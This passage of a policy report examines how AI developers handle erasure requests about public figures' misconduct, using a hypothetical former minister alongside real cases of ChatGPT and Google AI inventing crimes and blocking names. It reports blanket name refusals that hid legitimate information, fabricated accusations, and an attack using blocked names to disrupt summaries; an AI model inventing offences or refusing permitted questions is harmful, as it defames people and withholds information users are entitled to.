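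The facts closest to a conviction are often about other people and about institutions:

- **Victims.** If the model forgets the verdict but remembers that two firms complained about the contract, the firms look like losing bidders making an unproven accusation.
- **Co-defendants.** Reske's conviction would remain while Morvay's disappeared, so the model would remember who paid the bribes and not who took them. Nobody would have decided that Reske deserved this.
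- **Institutions.** The ministry's new tender rules would seem to have no cause, and an auditor or journalist would lose the explanation.

The worst outcome would be for the model to name somebody else instead. Asked which deputy minister took the bribes, it might name Ilse Tarn, who held the same post and appears in the same articles. The change from Karachi to Tokyo shows that an altered model can confidently give a wrong answer, although it is only one example.

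Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such errors. Savelli and colleagues avoided facts that overlap between their invented people, which makes scoring cleaner but means that none of them could be another's victim or accomplice. Other benchmarks include material that the forget and retain sets share, or check facts related to the target, but none of them measures how a model's answers change about the other people connected to a crime. A developer would have to write its own questions about everyone named in the reports before changing the weights, and discard the change if the model's answers got worse.

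### What a developer could truthfully promise

An honest promise has to name what the developer changed and what it tested. The survey by Xu and colleagues treats a claim of removal as unsupported if necessary tests are missing, and as limited to the questions and dates covered if the model passes them. On that basis a developer could promise Morvay that:

- it will leave the reports she identifies out of the data for the next model it trains from the beginning, although other pages may carry the same fact;
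- on a stated date, a named version of the model did not give the conviction in response to a stated number of direct and indirect questions, in stated languages;
- it checked what the model says about the other people in the case, and will tell her if it had to leave some facts in place to protect them;
- it will repeat the tests after each update and act if the conviction returns.

A developer that has only suppressed a person's conviction in a model could not truthfully say that it has deleted the conviction, that nobody can recover it, or that the change reaches copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Changing the weights also would not stop an assistant from finding the newspaper's report on the web. Ren and colleagues note that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, so a developer that tells a regulator it has "erased" the fact is claiming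 more than it knows.

Some methods, including ERUF, put the change in a small add-on that works alongside the original weights. This is attractive in the case of a former official, because the developer could remove the add-on if Morvay ran for mayor. But if the developer can restore the conviction at will, it has not been erased. Xu and colleagues observe in *FIT to Forget* that such methods leave the original weights unchanged, so the information can remain there and come back.

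## How can an assistant stop repeating a story without retraining?

Even if a developer cannot truthfully promise to erase Edda Morvay's bribery conviction from a model's weights, it can stop its assistant from mentioning the conviction. When an assistant with web access answers a question, it usually fetches some pages, passes them to the model together with the developer's instructions, and shows the user what the model writes. The developer can intervene at any of these steps without changing the weights. These controls are inexpensive, and the developer can lift them if Morvay runs for mayor. They differ in how much other information they hide and in whether users can tell that something is missing.

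### Four controls outside the weights

The closest equivalent to delisting is to leave the newspaper's report out of the pages the assistant fetches. Someone who asks about Morvay then gets an ordinary answer about her career, with no sign that the assistant skipped a page. If the developer does this only for questions that name her, the report still turns up for questions about the dredging affair. If it blocks the page for every question, users also lose part of the history of the affair. Either way, the conviction may still appear, because a model that summarises fetched pages can also draw on what it learned in training (Binns and Edwards, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, 2024).

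The developer can also put an instruction in the system prompt. Binns and Edwards suggest that the prompt could refer to a list of people who have made erasure requests and tell the model to avoid mentioning them. They doubt this would be foolproof and expect it to make the assistant less useful to people with good reasons to ask. A developer that publishes its prompts, as xAI does, would also reveal the names of people who want something hidden, but if it kept its prompts secret, outsiders couldn't check whose names were listed.

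Instructions are also unreliable. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) examined requests that an assistant forget part of a conversation. Google's small Gemma 3 models disclosed the exchange less often when software excluded it from their stored memory than when they were instructed to forget it. The experiment used few records and concerned private conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about a public conviction. But it fits the idea that withholding a page from an assistant is safer than supplying the page and asking the assistant to ignore it.

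An output filter checks the finished answer. The simplest kind looks for an exact string, such as a full name. A filter for "Edda Morvay" would miss "the deputy minister who took money over the dredging contract" and would catch answers about other people named Edda Morvay. A more capable filter uses a second model to judge the answer. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested one on AI agents that remember earlier sessions. The second model knew the task, the recipient, the purpose and which kinds of information the agent could disclose, but not the secrets themselves. On 84 tasks with privacy limits, the average completion rate rose from 21.4 to 54.8 percent, largely because those tasks required the agent to leave out unrelated details. The filter also made agents refuse more of the ordinary tasks.

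A filter like this could keep the conviction in an answer about corruption at the ports and remove it from an answer to a landlord. But in the experiment, the filter had an explicit list of what it could allow. In a real chat, the developer rarely knows who is asking or why.

Filters can also act on the question. Binns and Edwards describe a model that detects prompts likely to draw out personal data and warns the user, asks for a new wording, or rewrites the prompt itself. Silent rewriting seems the worst of these options when the prompt is about a political candidate, because a voter would get an answer to a question they had not asked.

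The bluntest control is to refuse whenever a name appears.

| Control | What someone asking about Morvay sees | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the report at retrieval | A normal answer without the conviction, unless the weights supply it | The report, and for every question if the block is not limited to her name |
| Instruction to the model | A normal answer, a vague one or a refusal | Whatever the model wrongly takes the instruction to cover |
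| Output filter | An answer with something missing, or one that stops | True statements that resemble the forbidden one |
| Refusal on the name | An error message | Everything about her, and about everyone who shares her name |

The user often can't tell which of these has happened. The kind of notice the Oversight Board recommends would help, but the model should not write it, because models' stated reasons for refusing are unreliable. The developer's software could add a fixed sentence instead. If that sentence appeared only with the names of people who had won a removal, a landlord who saw it would infer that Morvay had something to hide, so it would have to appear with answers about private people generally.

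### The names ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users found that it would not answer "Who is David Mayer?" The assistant began an answer, deleted it and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, and that the chat then ended. It also happened when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt did not contain the name spelled normally, so the software was probably checking the model's output as well as the user's input. The half-written answers also show that the model could still write about someone called David Mayer.

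Users soon found five more names that produced the same error:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of bribery;
- Jonathan Turley, an American law professor and Fox News commentator, whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment;
- Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten;
- David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC;
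- Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who tests data protection rules on himself.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. By Tuesday it had fixed that name, but the other five still triggered the error, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports. The company declined to comment on individual cases, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*

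Explanations for the other blocks are therefore partly guesswork. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes that Scorza had written in 2023 about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Binns and Edwards describe a similar case from the same year. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, discovered that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead and asked OpenAI to erase his data. He reported that OpenAI put a filter on his name instead. He thought this fell short of erasure and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not seem to have done.

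Other names don't fit this explanation. Zittrain said he had not asked for anything, and Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him. *The New York Times* cited work by both men in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media got normal answers when it tried the names of other writers cited there.

The blocks hid far more than the false statements. Turley had argued before Congress against impeaching Donald Trump, and a student who asked about that testimony got an error message. Residents of Hood's town could not ask ChatGPT about their own mayor. Turley complained that the program defamed academics and then "effectively erased" them. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre that Zittrain directs, quotes him comparing the message to Windows' "blue screen of death". Refusing like this would be a poor response to a politician's erasure request, because it would hide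 the politician's votes, speeches and promises along with the old scandal.

Blocking a name harms other people who share it. One candidate for the David Mayer in question was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at the age of 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and the professor's family said this had disrupted his travel, banking and academic correspondence. OpenAI would not say whether the block had anything to do with him, but both problems arose because a computer system treated a name as if it identified a single person. While the block lasted, ChatGPT would have ended the chat if any David Mayer pasted in his CV, or if a teacher pasted in a class list that included a pupil of that name.

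Attackers could also use blocked names to interfere with the chatbot, according to a theory from the technology site Ars Technica relayed by the magazine Entrepreneur. If the filter also stops the assistant when a name appears on a page it has fetched, someone could keep users from getting a summary of a report on a minister by posting a blocked name in the comments below it.

After OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT replied that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked which one the user meant. A better system should start with that question. Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need to find ways to make shared names unique. A removal could then apply to Edda Morvay, the former deputy minister for ports, and not to everyone who shares her name. The developer would need to keep more information about her, including a description of what the system is supposed to forget,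 but that seems better than blocking answers about every Edda Morvay.

### OpenAI's nine factors

OpenAI now publishes criteria that are much more careful than a list of names. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people can ask it to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. The person sends proof of identity, links to chats that contain the information, and precise reasons why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Reviewers may take nine factors into account. Here is how they might apply to Morvay's conviction after fifteen years at the garden centre:

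| Factor | What OpenAI considers | Morvay's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | Whether the information relates to a public or professional role | Favours keeping it, since she took the bribes in office |
| Accuracy and truthfulness | Whether it is wrong, misleading or incomplete | Favours keeping it, if the answer says when a conviction is spent |
| Ongoing relevance | How old it is, and whether it reflects the person's situation now | Favours removal |
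| Nature and sensitivity | Whether it is particularly sensitive, such as health or religion | Unclear, since criminal records are not among the examples |
| Public interest | Whether it informs public debate or helps people judge someone's role or conduct | Weaker than when she held office |
| Impact on the individual | Unfair or continuing effects on private life, safety or opportunities | Favours removal if she is losing customers |
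| Official sources | Whether it comes from a public authority, and whether people still need it | Unclear, since a court gave the verdict but her circumstances have changed |
| Criminal convictions, allegations, or misconduct | The outcome of proceedings, the time passed and any continuing public interest | Leans towards removal |
| Children | Whether the person was a child at the time | Does not apply |

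No factor is decisive alone, and one weighty factor may outweigh several others. Two sensible reviewers could therefore decide Morvay's request differently, as they could under the CJEU's eight factors in *GC and Others*. Still, OpenAI's first factor is a good one because it has reviewers consider whether the information is connected to the person's public role, not just whether the person is famous. They would rightly treat a minister's illness differently from a minister's bribe.

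The factor on misconduct is less helpful because it groups convictions, allegations and other wrongdoing together, with no indication of how much less an unproven allegation should count than a verdict. The page also has no guidance on what happens if a person returns to politics after a removal, whether a removal covers questions about the event as well as the person, or whether it applies outside the person's own country.

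A further weakness is that OpenAI assesses accuracy from the information in the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". This may not matter much when a shopkeeper sends a judgment clearing him. But suppose a former minister disputes a newspaper's allegation and attaches a letter from his lawyer. The newspaper may have documents that support the story, but the process OpenAI describes does not include asking for them. The forged acquittal that fooled Google's reviewers shows how such a process can fail. When someone with a public role disputes an allegation that no court has settled, it seems better for the assistant to report both the allegation and the denial than for OpenAI to pick a side on one party's evidence.

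Outsiders can't check how OpenAI uses the factors, because it does not publish how many removal requests it receives, how many it approves or how many come from officials. The closest figures are in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests that year and fulfilled 739,248 of them, about 98 percent, in whole or in part. Most were probably from users deleting their own data, since the report gives failure to verify an account as an example of why OpenAI might deny a request. The figures don't show whether a politician could get a conviction removed from ChatGPT's answers.

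Google's delisting figures have serious gaps, but they at least show that it refused most requests from officials. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) notes that Microsoft has also released aggregate data on the requests it receives. The paper's own findings are a reason to want such data from AI developers. Regulators found 205 violations of the right to erasure in the GDPR's first five years, across all kinds of organisation, and 41 percent came from misjudging whether a request was valid. Such mistakes are thus common even when the data sit in an ordinary database.

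### What other developers offer

As of November 2026, Google had no dedicated way to request erasure from Gemini or from AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search, according to *AI Right to Be Forgotten* (van Lynden, 2026). Van Lynden founded a Dutch reputation firm that sells help with such requests, so he has an interest in making the process look difficult. But his claim is consistent with Google's description of its delisting process, which covers "search properties" such as Google Search, Image Search, Video Search and Google News. The gap is odd because Google has already weighed the competing interests in millions of cases and could apply those decisions to its own assistant.

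Van Lynden argues that Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Perplexity are each data controllers for their assistants, so a person has to approach each one separately. He says that in his firm's experience, AI developers often require an account and often miss the GDPR's one-month deadline. Binns and Edwards report that in March 2023 very few large model providers mentioned data protection in their terms. A year later most did, but the remedies were still sketchy.

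Written rules about public figures are even less detailed. The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives the example that a model may share a public official's office phone number but not a personal one. That distinction is sensible for contact details, but it does not help much with an old conviction, which was public from the beginning. The Oversight Board found that most large developers tell their users not to break local laws, but that it was unclear how the companies handle laws that conflict with human rights standards. A minister who wants a true report removed may rely on such a law.

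### Do assistants respect delistings?

Suppose Morvay has persuaded Google to delist the newspaper's report. According to van Lynden, an assistant can still get the story from at least three places: a search engine's index, the AI developer's own crawlers and index, and the model's weights. Google's decision affects only the search engine's index.

Even there, it might not work, because what Google hides depends on where the search comes from. If an assistant's servers send the search from the United States, the page could appear in the results even though the person asking is in Morvay's town. Delisting also applies to particular web addresses, so a copy of the article on another site stays visible unless she asked Google to delist that too.

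Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether delisting a page from search results stops AI tools from using it. The nearest evidence is a Columbia Journalism Review test of eight AI search tools on material from 20 news publishers. Several tools appeared to ignore publishers' instructions to crawlers, and tools cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. The test did not involve delisted pages, and it included Grok 2 and a beta version of Grok 3, so newer tools may behave differently. But a tool that ignores a newspaper's instruction not to fetch an article would probably not be affected by a search engine's private decision to hide it.

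A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit people who have won delistings and agree to take part, and then:

1. ask each assistant about the person by name, from inside the person's country and from outside Europe;
2. repeat the questions with web search switched off, to see whether the weights supply the story;
3. record whether the answer repeats the delisted information and which pages it cites;
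4. ask about the event without the name, to check that the assistant can still find the story.

If the story appeared only with web search on, the developer could fix the problem at the retrieval step. Officials would be harder to recruit than private people, because few officials have won delistings and fewer would want to draw attention to them.

The GDPR helps somewhat to spread erasures between companies. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made personal data public and has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased too. This rule suits a newspaper that deletes an article better than a search company, which did not publish the article and has usually promised to protect the requester's identity. So Morvay's surest route is still to ask the AI developer directly, which also lets the developer make its own judgment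 about her public role.

### From the affair to the person

Delisting depends on what a person types into a search box, and each search is handled separately, but the meaning of a question in a chat depends on what came before. Suppose Morvay has won a removal that applies only to questions about her by name. A student asks an assistant why the ports ministry changed its tender rules in 2010. The assistant explains the bribery affair and names Morvay, as the results of a search for the affair would. The student then asks "What does she do now?" and, after that, "Tell me more about Edda Morvay."

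If the assistant judges each message separately, it will discuss the conviction in reply to the second question, which does not contain her name, but leave it out in reply to the third. That is silly, because the conviction is still on the student's screen. It makes more sense to judge the conversation as a whole. The student started from the affair and already knows about the verdict, so the assistant can keep discussing it.

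The question about what she does now is harder. The judges in *Google Spain* worried about a profile that joins someone's past to their present name. An assistant that goes from the verdict to the address of her garden centre builds the same profile, starting from the affair instead of her name. The student could also do this with a search engine, by looking up the affair and then her name, but the assistant would do it in one step. For someone who has left public life, it seems reasonable for the assistant to answer fully about the affair and decline to look up where she works today. If she is running for mayor, the developer should have lifted the removal and the assistant should answer the question in full.

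If a landlord begins with her name, the assistant describes her career and leaves out the conviction, as the removal requires. But he may then ask, "Was she ever convicted of anything?" Companies already disagree about whether delisting covers searches that combine a name with other words, but a search engine can leave a page out of its results without making a statement, while the assistant has to reply in words. "No" would be a lie. "I can't discuss that" would suggest that she has a conviction, unless the assistant says the same about every private person. This uniform refusal is probably the best available answer. It also prevents the landlord from learning that another applicant has a clean record, though an assistant's failure to find a conviction was never good evidence of that.

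The uniform refusal fails for another Edda Morvay, a nurse with no connection to any ministry. If the landlord asks whether she is the woman from the dredging affair and the assistant refuses to answer, she may lose the flat. The assistant should be able to say that the former deputy minister is a different person when it has good evidence for this. But if it confirms the difference whenever the answer is no and refuses whenever the answer is yes, a persistent user can infer that a refusal means yes, so no filter setting protects both women completely.

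Memory makes the boundary harder to draw. If the landlord asked about the dredging affair in March and about a prospective tenant in June, an assistant that remembers both conversations could connect them without his asking. The developer could exclude the earlier conversation when the landlord asks about her by name. But Ramesh found that removing an exchange from an assistant's memory still left that memory detectably different from one that had never contained it, partly because the exchange may already have influenced what the assistant stored afterwards.

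## What happens when an AI system gets the misconduct wrong or out of date?

Edda Morvay's conviction is real, so her request depends on whether people still need to know about it. Many people who complain about AI assistants object instead that the assistant made up an offence, blamed them for someone else's, or repeated an accusation without mentioning that a court had rejected it. These errors can look alike to a reader, but they need different remedies. People often ask for deletion, which can make an incomplete answer misleading.

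### Invented offences

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the privacy group noyb filed for him in Norway, the story was false but included his real home town, the number of his sons and roughly the age gap between them.

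Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb then argued that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. It asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. noyb argued that Ireland should not handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, but the Irish regulator took the lead in 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing. Meanwhile, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb says the false information is still in the system, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

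It is unclear what OpenAI could delete, because there may be no false record in the model's weights. The training data probably contained no page accusing Holmen of killing anyone. The model seems to have combined a little information about him with invented details. OpenAI could still train it to answer that it doesn't know who he is, which is also the right answer for a private person.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google over 22 answers that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025. Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists the answers, which include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools invented all of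 this, including the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of it is true.

An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible for the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is difficult when software wrote the statement. Starbuck relies mainly on these points:

- In December 2023 and February 2024 he complained on X about earlier falsehoods and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee who had corresponded with him wrote that she had tried to help, failed and resigned.
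- Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers.
- Google's AI told him that it had a deliberate bias against people whose politics its executives disliked.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and she thought it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the right staff. She also declined to disregard the AI's supposed confession, though she called the theory behind it "sensational", a word the legal commentator Calvert (2026) repeated in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

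The confession is poor evidence because a model's statements about how it was trained are unreliable. Google also argued that manipulative prompts had produced it. The letters matter much more, because they could show that people at Google knew. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which the two sides must exchange evidence, but no court has yet decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck had earlier brought and later dropped a similar suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

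Google's best precedent is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The company had warned users that answers could be wrong, and nobody had shown that anyone there could have known that this answer was probably wrong. Judge Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled on the kind of evidence she did not have yet. For example, she could not tell which warnings Google's users had seen.

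### Somebody else's offence

In 2023 constituents told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT was generating claims that he had served a prison sentence for bribery, according to Fortune (2023). Hood was actually the whistleblower in a real bribery case at the banknote company Securency, and a court had commended his courage, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2024). Articles about the case put his name close to words like "bribes" and "prison", and a model that has learned this association but not his role can easily list him among the offenders.

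Hood announced that he would sue OpenAI, which would have been the first case of its kind. He later dropped the plan, telling The Courier, a local newspaper, that cost was "a huge factor". By the end of 2024, ChatGPT would not write his name.

James Keene's case against Google resembles Hood's. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised how Keene befriended Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison to help the FBI. Hall is serving a life sentence, but Keene's complaint alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, attributed that sentence to Keene. One cited Wikipedia, which he says contained no such statement. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go forward. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false claims had continued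 into late September. He has not yet proved these allegations.

The clearest ruling so far is LG München I (2026), which a regional court in Munich, Germany, issued on 28 May 2026 on a claim by a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the publisher's online shop. People who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned another company and did not mention the publisher.

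Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, so that it was responsible only once someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The judges disagreed, for four main reasons:

- The overview summarised and evaluated the pages in its own words, and made claims that none of them contained.
- Only Google controls the software that wrote it.
- Links to the sources do not excuse a false summary, because many people read no further, just as they read only a headline.
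- The publishers could not have sued the websites, which had never made the claim.

The court ordered Google to stop making the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is interim, and Google has said it will appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June.

The publishers could not use the GDPR because it protects only people, so they relied on a German right that protects a company's reputation. A German politician in the same position could probably use both. Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech by October, and calls the underlying mistake "entity conflation".

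### An accusation without its outcome

Suppose the court had acquitted Morvay in 2009, and an assistant told users only that prosecutors charged her with taking bribes in 2008. The statement would be true, but most readers would conclude that she was probably guilty.

There seems to be no reported court case about an AI answer of this kind. The nearest is *GC and Others*, which concerned search results. Most of the articles that Google listed under the name of BH, a French politician, did not mention his discharge. In the United States, a lawsuit would face the problem that defeated the claimant in *Martin v Hearst*, which is that a true report of a charge does not become false when the charge no longer stands. European law is more helpful because the GDPR requires data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Morvay could therefore argue under Article 16 that the developer must add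 the acquittal.

AI systems are probably prone to mentioning a criminal charge and leaving out the acquittal, for two reasons. A model trained before the verdict cannot have learned about it. Newspapers also often cover an arrest more fully than an acquittal, so even a later model's training data may include many more documents about the charge. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants leave out an acquittal, but a simple test would be to ask them about a few hundred officials whom courts had cleared.

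### What a person has to prove

The main European ruling on inaccurate information is *TU and RE v Google* (2022), a CJEU case about links in search results. TU held senior positions and shares in several investment companies, and RE was his partner. A website run by an American company had published articles criticizing the investment companies' model, with pictures of the couple in luxury vehicles. Other publications had accused the website's operator of publishing damaging reports and then offering to remove them for money. TU and RE asked Google to delist the articles, saying they contained false claims. Google refused because the articles concerned the couple's business and it could not tell whether the claims were false.

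The CJEU accepted that people with a role in public life have to tolerate more scrutiny. But if a part of the page that is more than minor is inaccurate, searchers' freedom of information no longer counts in favour of keeping the link. A minister therefore has as good a claim as a shopkeeper against a false accusation. In practice, a request goes as follows:

1. The person has to show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, or that a part of it is which is not minor in relation to the whole.
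2. She has to supply only the evidence that she can reasonably be expected to find.
3. If this evidence is sufficient, the search company must delist the page. It does not have to investigate the facts itself or arrange a debate with the publisher.
4. If the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious, the company may refuse, and she can go to a regulator or a court.
5. If the company learns that such proceedings are under way, it must add a warning about them to the search results.

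The person does not need a court ruling against the publisher first, not even a provisional one. Google would have preferred to require a ruling, since a judgment is easy to check. But the CJEU thought this would burden people unreasonably. TU and RE, for example, would have had to sue a company on another continent. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2023 that they had not shown the articles to be manifestly inaccurate, so the articles stayed in the results. They won only on the thumbnail pictures, which Google had shown without any context.

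The requirement that the false part not be minor is especially useful when the person asking for removal is powerful. If a newspaper reported that Morvay took €80,000 when the judgment says €60,000, she should not be able to use this mistake to hide the whole report. An assistant can give the correct figure, which a search engine linking to someone else's page cannot do.

The test works less well for claims a model has invented. Holmen can send a certificate showing he has no criminal record, but a politician falsely accused of harassment has no document proving it never happened. The Munich court's reasoning suggests a fairer rule. It saw no reason to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. So if someone disputes an accusation, the developer should look for a source that supports it, and remove the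 accusation if there is none. The burden of proof in *TU and RE* makes more sense when a real publisher has made the claim.

### How deletion can add an error

Return to the version of events in which the court acquitted Morvay. Suppose forty pages in a developer's collection report the charge and six report the acquittal, and she asks the developer to erase everything about the case. Suppose also that its software finds and removes each page with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all six acquittal pages disappear is

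0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

and the chance that at least one page about the charge survives is

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99

Multiplying these gives about 0.52, so slightly more than half the time, the collection would keep the charge but lose the acquittal. If the software finds 99 percent of the pages, this still happens about 31 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real removals are not independent and one surviving page may not be enough for a model to learn the charge. But the side with fewer reports is generally easier to lose, and for people whom courts have cleared, that is likely to be the acquittal.

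Filters can have the same effect. A filter that blocks any sentence linking Morvay to bribery also blocks "the court acquitted Morvay of bribery". It might still allow an answer that describes her only as the deputy minister whose contract led to a criminal trial, without mentioning her acquittal.

The fact that Hood reported the bribes protects him. If a developer removed that fact from a model but left the association between his name and the scandal, the original mistake could happen again. Changing the weights can also damage what a model knows about other people in the same story, and a model that has lost a fact may guess. Holmen's experience suggests how bad such a guess can be when the model has little other information.

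Deletion may sometimes be better than leaving an error alone. If a developer removed every trace of an accusation and the assistant then said it had no information, a person cleared of wrongdoing might well prefer that to a fair account of the trial. But developers cannot yet guarantee complete removal from a model's weights. Silence about a public figure also has a drawback, because voters may have heard about the charge elsewhere and want to know how it ended.

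### Correction, context or deletion?

| Remedy | What changes | When it suits a public figure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A true statement replaces the false one | Documents show what really happened, and it matters to the public | The developer has to decide what is true |
| Added context | The accusation stays, with its outcome, date or any dispute about it | Someone really made the accusation | The accusation keeps circulating |
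| Deletion | The assistant stops mentioning the claim | The claim is false and has no true counterpart worth reporting | It may also remove evidence that clears the person |

Correcting the error is best for Hood, because his part in the Securency affair is to his credit and a matter of public interest, and people in his town should be able to read about it. The correction should say "Hood reported the bribes", which explains his role. "Hood was not involved in paying bribes" keeps his name next to the offence and leaves readers wondering why anyone thought he was.

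When a court has acquitted a public figure or prosecutors have dropped the charges, the best remedy is to add context. A deputy minister's trial is a public event, and people may have good reasons to ask why the prosecution failed, especially if she had influence over the prosecutors. The assistant should give the outcome in the same sentence as the charge, in keeping with the duty in *GC and Others* to show the current legal position first. If the dispute is ongoing, the assistant should say so, as *TU and RE* requires of search companies. Retrieval works well for this, because a page about the verdict can correct a model whose training ended before the verdict.

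An AI system should delete an invented claim rather than add context to it. "Holmen denies killing his sons" would make a story with no basis sound like an unresolved case. The 22 statements about Starbuck should also be deleted if they are as baseless as he says, and the same would apply to invented claims about a head of government. An assistant may still have to mention an invented accusation when a user asks about it directly, and should then say that it has found no source for it. Adding context does work when the software has attributed an offence to the wrong person, because both the offence and the offender are real. In the Munich case, Google's overview for the same search sensibly carried a note by the time of the ruling, telling readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

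### Does liability make developers remove true reports?

Developers might respond to such lawsuits by making their systems say less about everyone. A company can be sued for a false accusation but is unlikely to be sued for omitting a true one, and voters rarely notice the omission. A politician could exploit this by sending a letter that calls an accurate report defamatory. Judge Adams let Starbuck's case continue partly because of letters that she had not read, so a developer may face expensive discovery even if it would eventually win.

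The most direct evidence is the block on Hood's name in ChatGPT, which hid his work as mayor along with the false accusation. OpenAI has not explained the block, but it is reasonable to infer that his legal threat led to it. The web host that made Página 66 take down its report after a false copyright claim had a similar incentive.

Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they noted that it had offered nothing to support this. After the complaint, Google's overview became more precise and still named the publisher. This is one example from a company in the middle of a lawsuit, but it shows that a developer can correct a false accusation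 and still mention the person.

How much true information disappears probably depends on what courts demand. The Munich order prohibits eight specific statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in the overviews, and leaves Google free to write anything accurate about either. Developers have little reason to block a name under an order like this, but they would have a strong reason under a rule that made them liable for ignoring any complaint, even a mistaken one. Since a complaint gives only one side of the story, developers should have to act only when there is evidence that a claim is false or when they can't find a source for it, and correcting the claim should be enough to satisfy the law.

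Liability also helps some people more than others. Hood could not afford to sue, even though a court had praised his conduct. People with more money can, and developers are most likely to take their complaints seriously, whether the report in question is false or true.

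## Which rule gives the best answers in hard cases?

A developer can correct a false accusation, but when a report is true it has to decide whether its assistant should repeat it. Most proposals for making that decision come close to one of five rules:

1. Full record: the assistant may mention any true information that someone lawfully made public, however old it is and whoever it concerns.
2. Fixed time: the assistant stops mentioning a wrong once a set period has passed.
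3. Power: the assistant mentions a wrong for as long as the person holds, seeks or trades on power, and then stops. Power means public office, or any position that lets someone decide things for other people or handle their money.
4. Weighing: a reviewer decides each request on its facts, and no single fact settles it.
5. Question: the model keeps the knowledge, but the assistant mentions a wrong only when it bears on what the user is trying to find out.

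The fixed-time, power and weighing rules, like delisting, limit only answers to questions that ask about a person by name. Under all five rules, a user who asks about a scandal still learns who was involved.

### Who defends each rule?

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court came closest to the full-record rule in 2021, when it ruled against a right to be forgotten. The ruling still lets judges deal with abuses case by case, and an earlier case shows why. A television programme about the 1993 Candelária massacre in Rio de Janeiro included a man whom the authorities had suspected and later cleared. In 2013 another of the country's top courts upheld his right "not to be remembered against his will", as Belli explains in *The right to be forgotten is not compatible with the Brazilian Constitution*.

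Zhavoronkov and colleagues defend something similar for AI models, arguing that a right to erase accurate data hinders "maximally truthful AI". This seems to confuse being truthful with disclosing every fact. An assistant that describes a shopkeeper without mentioning his spent conviction says nothing false, unless the user asked whether he had one.

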